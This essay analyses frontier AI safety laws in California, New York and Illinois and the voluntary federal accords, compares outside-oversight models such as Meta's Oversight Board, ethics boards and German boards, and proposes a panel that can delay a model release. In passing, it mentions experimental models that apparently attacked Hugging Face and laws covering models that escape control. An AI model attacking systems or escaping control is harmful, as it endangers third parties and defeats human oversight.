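Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that share a template. Their main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires these developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that honestly reported using no outside evaluators would seem to comply.

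New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to IRMI. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reported that legislators removed the original bill's outside audit requirement and whistleblower protections. On outside assessment, the amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, closely resembles California's law.

The table compares the six sets of rules.

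| Law | Outside assessment | Who decides | Staff who report risks | Affected people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | In the code, with exceptions | Code asks developers to assign responsibility for risks | EU whistleblower law protects them | May complain to national authorities |
| California SB 53 | Developer describes any use of it | Developer describes its internal governance | Protects some safety staff and requires an anonymous channel | May report incidents |
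| New York RAISE Act | Developer describes any use of it | As in California; developer also names large owners to the state | No protection in the act | May report incidents |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audit from 2028 | As in New York; auditor also assesses internal controls | As in California | May report incidents |
| California SB 813 | Voluntary | No requirement | No protection in the act | State may consult groups that speak for them |
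| California AB 1405 | Rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one | No requirement | Protects auditors' own employees | May report auditors' misconduct |

None of these laws gives affected people a part in a release decision. The European code mentions community consultations as one way to study risks, but developers can choose other methods. In California, New York and Illinois, the public can report serious incidents. Officials must review developers' reports, but only "may" review those from the public.

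The laws also don't fully reveal who makes the decisions. Developers have to describe their governance in general terms, but they don't have to name the person who approved a particular model. New York and Illinois make private companies list everyone who owns at least 5 per cent, but publicly traded companies only have to list owners of at least 50 per cent. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of Meta's votes but a much smaller part of its shares, so it's unclear whether Meta would have to list him.

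Many harms fall outside the three state laws. Each defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also commit a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, escape control, or help make a weapon of mass destruction. The laws probably don't cover a model that helps someone break into a hospital's network when asked in Swahili, because a person is directing the attack. They also don't cover a chatbot that makes a lonely teenager dependent on it.

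### The Illinois audits

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The governor signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026. Cooley (2026) saw it as a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them prove that their procedures work, and compared its audits to those under the EU's Digital Services Act.

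The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the developer to give the auditor all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can pay the auditor but can't make the fee depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. That last rule could be a problem for Accenture, which has a joint business group with Anthropic. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

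The auditor checks whether the developer obeyed the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure, not whether a model is safe enough. If a framework lets the chief executive accept a serious risk and he follows the correct procedure, the auditor may have no grounds to object. The audits are also annual, so a report criticising a release could come out many months after it.

The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The smallest developers that the audit rule covers have annual revenue of $500 million, so the maximum first penalty is 0.2 per cent of their revenue for a year. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. The act gives victims no new right to sue, although they keep any rights under other laws.

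### Protection for employees who speak up

California and Illinois forbid developers to silence or punish certain employees who report catastrophic dangers. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomed that state's secure reporting channel and its requirement that developers tell staff about their rights. But both states' laws cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) noted this limit in California's law. An engineer who found the Swahili fault while improving translations might have to rely on more general whistleblower laws.

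Both laws also require large developers to let these employees report anonymously and to update them every month on the investigation. Officers and directors must see the reports at least once a quarter, except any that accuse them personally. That could help a board's safety committee, which otherwise depends on management for its information.

The Illinois act's reporting protections cover employees who report to state or federal authorities or to people inside the company with the power to act, but not those who report to outside evaluators. Tomek Korbak wrote that OpenAI had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, and these protections probably wouldn't cover an employee in that position.

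### California's rules for auditors

California passed two more laws in September 2026 to create a market for outside assessment. SB 813 requires the state to set criteria by 2028 for designating expert auditors, called independent verification organisations. The California State Senate described this framework as voluntary, and the final text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) confirms that no developer has to hire such an organisation. The state will also convene working groups on the criteria, and these must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but not anyone whom an AI system has harmed.

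Under an early draft of SB 813, if a certified model injured someone, the judge would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. In the final version, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. This change is better for victims, but it gives developers less reason to volunteer for an audit.

From 2029, AB 1405 will allow only registered auditors to check whether AI companies' internal controls comply with California law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), individuals may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, which closes one of the gaps that Bak-Coleman found in evaluators' own standard. Legislators dropped a 12-month ban on joining the company afterwards. The auditor must report what it couldn't examine, but only to the company, and the act doesn't require either of them to publish the report.

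### Voluntary federal promises

The federal government relies on companies' cooperation. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of advanced models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished 17 months ago* (2026).

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court. The auditor isn't known to have any right to delay a release. A board committee would add the most at companies that lack one, but a controlling founder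 could probably replace its members.

Two Senate bills introduced in 2025 would go further. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who report dangers from AI. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would bar developers from releasing an advanced model unless they took part in a federal testing programme. Neither is known to have become law.

### Meta's Oversight Board

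Users who disagree with Meta's decision about a post can appeal to its Oversight Board, which chooses the cases it hears. Under the board's charter, Meta must carry out a ruling unless doing so could break the law. On general policy, the board can only make recommendations, which Meta must answer publicly but may reject.

A Cambodian case in 2023 involved both kinds of decision. Hun Sen, then the prime minister, had threatened his opponents with violence in a Facebook video, and Meta had left it online. The board ordered Meta to remove the video, and Meta did. It also recommended suspending his accounts for six months, but Meta declined.

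Meta has followed some of the board's recommendations. For example, it began telling more users which rule they had broken. But when Meta changed many of its content rules in January 2025, the board complained that the company had acted hastily, without showing that it had studied the effects on human rights. The board could not stop these changes, which affected billions of posts, even though it could overrule Meta on a single video.

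A model release is more like that change of rules than a single post. Meta can restore a post that it removed by mistake, but a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. The board can take up to 90 days to decide an ordinary case, though it can decide urgent ones much faster. The company's duty to answer recommendations in public would transfer easily to AI releases. So would paying the members through a separate trust, which makes it harder for the company to punish them for an unwelcome ruling.

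### Research ethics boards

American research ethics boards can veto studies. The Common Rule, a federal regulation, covers most research on people that the US government conducts or funds. Under the rule, any study that requires review needs a board's approval, and the board can demand changes or refuse. The university or hospital can cancel an approved study but can't go ahead with a rejected one.

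Each board needs at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no other tie to the institution. The same person can fill both roles. The outsider has little power alone, because the board decides by majority. On a board of seven, four members make a quorum and three of those four can approve a study. The board can vote without the outsider unless that person is also the non-scientist, who must be present.

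It's hard to tell how well these boards protect people. In 2009, the US Government Accountability Office reported that its investigators had invented a surgical product and submitted a fake study of it to three boards. Two rejected the study and one approved it. In 2023, the same office found that federal agencies had not properly assessed how effective the boards were. The veto changes researchers' behaviour, since they can't start without approval, but that doesn't prove it prevents many injuries.

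Requiring approval before work can proceed would be valuable at an AI company. A study can't begin until its ethics board approves it, whereas at OpenAI the chief executive's decision stands unless the directors intervene. The boards' criteria would suit AI less well. The boards mainly weigh the risks to a study's participants, who can normally refuse to join. Under the Common Rule, they should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying what the researchers learn. Those wider effects are the main concern with an AI model, and the people who bear them may never have agreed to the risk.

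### Patients in HIV research

People with HIV won a role in designing the trials of their medicines. In *Impure Science* (1996), the sociologist Steven Epstein described how activists taught themselves virology and statistics, protested at government agencies, and argued with researchers as near equals. From about 1990, they joined committees of the AIDS Clinical Trials Group, the US government's main network for testing HIV drugs. They shared in decisions about how to run trials but did not control those decisions.

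Patients have a weaker right in drug approval. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) appoints patient representatives to many of its advisory committees, often with a vote, but the committees only advise the agency. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) compared the committees' votes with the FDA's decisions from 2008 to 2015 and found that the agency disagreed with them in about a fifth of cases. In most of those cases, the agency's decision was stricter than the committee wanted.

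The activists had clear effects on research. They helped persuade scientists to admit people who were already taking other medicines, which made the trials more like real life. They also pressed for a scheme that gave experimental drugs to patients who couldn't join a trial. It's harder to measure how many lives this saved, because the drugs were also changing quickly.

People affected by a decision don't always want the same thing. By 1994, some HIV activists feared that fast approvals were leaving patients with little evidence about which drugs worked, and they asked for a larger trial of the drug saquinavir before its approval. Others wanted access as soon as possible. An AI developer that invited only one bereaved parent or one disabled user would hear one side of a similar disagreement.

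The HIV case is good evidence that people without scientific training can learn enough to improve technical decisions. But HIV patients had influence partly because researchers needed them to enrol in trials, and they could refuse. A developer can release a model without the cooperation of the hospital whose network the model might endanger, so affected communities would need a law or a contract to get similar influence.

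### Employees on German boards

German law gives employees seats on the supervisory boards of large companies. These boards appoint and dismiss the executives. Workforce representatives hold half the seats in companies with more than 2,000 employees in Germany, and a third in most companies with between 500 and 2,000. Some seats on the larger boards go to union representatives, who don't have to work for the company.

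Employee representatives with half the seats on a board have slightly less than half the power, because the shareholders' side can choose the chair if the two sides can't agree on one. If the ten employee representatives on a board of twenty oppose a plan and the ten shareholder representatives support it, the vote is tied. If a second vote is also tied, the chair gets an extra vote and the plan passes by 11 to 10.

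In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Jäger, Schoefer and Heining tested the weaker, one-third version. Germany abolished the requirement in 1994 for new stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept it for existing ones, so the economists could compare companies founded shortly before and after the change. Employee seats did not raise wages or, as critics had feared, discourage investment. If anything, companies with the seats had more capital. These results ease concerns about the financial cost of sharing a board, but they don't show that employees made products safer.

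Giving employees board seats doesn't guarantee that they will stop misconduct. Employee representatives held half the seats on Volkswagen's supervisory board while the company was cheating on emissions tests. Directors can't object to what they don't know about, and employees may be reluctant to endanger sales that support their jobs or, at AI companies, the value of their shares.

The German model is the most useful of the four for safety research. A supervisory board can require executives to get its consent for certain kinds of business decisions, although a three-quarters vote of the shareholders can override a refusal. An AI company could require similar consent before its executives moved computing power from safety research to products. Outside directors would then vote on the move beforehand, instead of learning months later that the safety team had run short of chips.

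### Objections to a binding say

Outsiders may not understand the evidence, but they don't have to design the safeguards. They can hire experts and ask the developer to show that its safeguards work. Specialists also disagree about what AI tests prove, and when California's legislators considered AB 1405, a representative of the state's Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature because AI auditing lacked objective standards and a register of auditors might include poor ones, according to Citizen Portal. Still, the HIV activists learned a difficult science, and ethics boards have included non-scientists in their decisions for decades.

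Delay can also do harm. A new model might help doctors or repair software flaws that criminals are already exploiting, and a cautious company could lose customers to a careless one. These are good reasons to limit delays and exempt urgent security fixes, but weaker reasons to reject every delay, since companies often postpone products themselves. For example, Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, and OpenAI postponed adult mode several times.

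Every extra person who sees confidential material might leak it. But outsiders can judge a release from test results and a description of the safeguards, without a copy of the model. The Illinois act lets developers make auditors read documents on site and restrict the notes they take. These rules reduce the risk of leaks, but an auditor who can't take notes will find it harder to notice that two documents contradict each other.

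Companies can use fees, friendships or the hope of a job to win over the people who are supposed to check them. A rival or a campaign group might do the same. Giving overseers long terms that can't be renewed would make this harder, and so would having several bodies choose the overseers and making overseers wait before they join a developer. These measures can't rule it out.

The objection about accountability is the hardest to answer. Directors answer to whoever elects them, and a minister answers to voters, but members of an outside panel may answer to nobody. If they mistakenly delay a useful medical model, patients can't vote them out. Zuckerberg isn't very accountable either, but that doesn't solve the problem. A better response is to give the panel a small power and make it explain each use in public, so that courts, legislators and voters can judge whether it should keep that power.

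### A panel that can delay a release

Suppose a state creates a panel of nine people with the power to delay a frontier model for up to 30 days. A public testing institute appoints three specialists. Unions, patients' groups and children's charities choose three more, and the state selects the last three at random from the general public. Members serve a single three-year term. Developers pay for the panel through a levy, much as New York and Illinois already charge developers for administering those states' acts.

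The procedure has six steps:

1. At least 21 days before a release, the developer sends the panel its test results, its planned safeguards, and any unresolved objections from staff or outside evaluators.
2. The panel can question employees and evaluators in private and ask for more tests.
3. Five of the nine members can vote to delay the release for 30 days, once for each model.
4. Within five days of any vote, including a vote to allow the release, the panel publishes its reasons and any dissent. It may leave out trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, but has to mark each omission.
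5. If the developer fixes the problem, the panel can end the delay early.
6. After 30 days the developer may release the model anyway, but the person who made that decision must sign a public reply.

Suppose the developer of the model that helps with break-ins in Swahili sends its documents on day 1 and plans the release for day 22. On day 6, an evaluator embedded at the company tells the panel that staff tested the safeguards only in English. The panel asks for tests in ten other languages and learns about the fault by day 14. On day 16 it votes 6 to 3 for a delay, which moves the release to day 52. The developer repairs the safeguards, new tests confirm the repair, and the panel lifts the delay on day 42, so the release is 20 days late.

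The panel should be careful about what it publishes on day 21. The new model isn't available yet, so attackers can't use it, but the developer's older models may have the same fault. The panel could report that the safeguards fail in some languages without naming them, and give the details after the developer has repaired every model.

The panel has the right to delay a release and publish its reasons, but not to veto the release. If the developer thinks the panel is wrong, it can wait until day 52 and release the model unchanged. By then customers, insurers and regulators will have read the panel's reasons. If an attacker later uses the fault against a hospital, the hospital's lawyers can quote those reasons.

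Some delays will be mistakes. Suppose each day of waiting costs the developer and its customers $2 million. The panel thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the fault will cause $1 billion in damage, and that a delay would halve that chance. The delay would then avoid about $50 million in expected damage. The 20 days cost $40 million, so they are worthwhile, but the full 30 days would cost $60 million, which is more than the damage avoided. The panel will rarely know these figures precisely, but the example shows why it should be able to end a delay early.

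The penalty for ignoring the panel matters just as much. If the fine were capped at $1 million, as it is in Illinois for a first violation, a developer could release the model on day 22, pay the fine and still save most of the $60 million that a full delay would cost. A contract with the panel would have the same weakness. The law would have to let a court order the developer to wait, or set a penalty that grows each day the developer disobeys.

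Developers could also try to avoid the panel by calling a new model a minor update, or by using it only inside the company, which is how OpenAI was using the experimental models that attacked Hugging Face. The law would need to define a major update and require a separate review before a dangerous model gets access to tools or the internet. That review might have to be finished within days, because researchers change experimental models constantly.

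The panel would have much less influence over safety research. It could mention in its reasons that nobody at the company works on safeguards in less widely used languages, and the developer would have to reply. But the developer could refuse to hire anyone and release the model on day 52. To change that, outsiders would also need a vote on the research budget, like the consent German supervisory boards can require.
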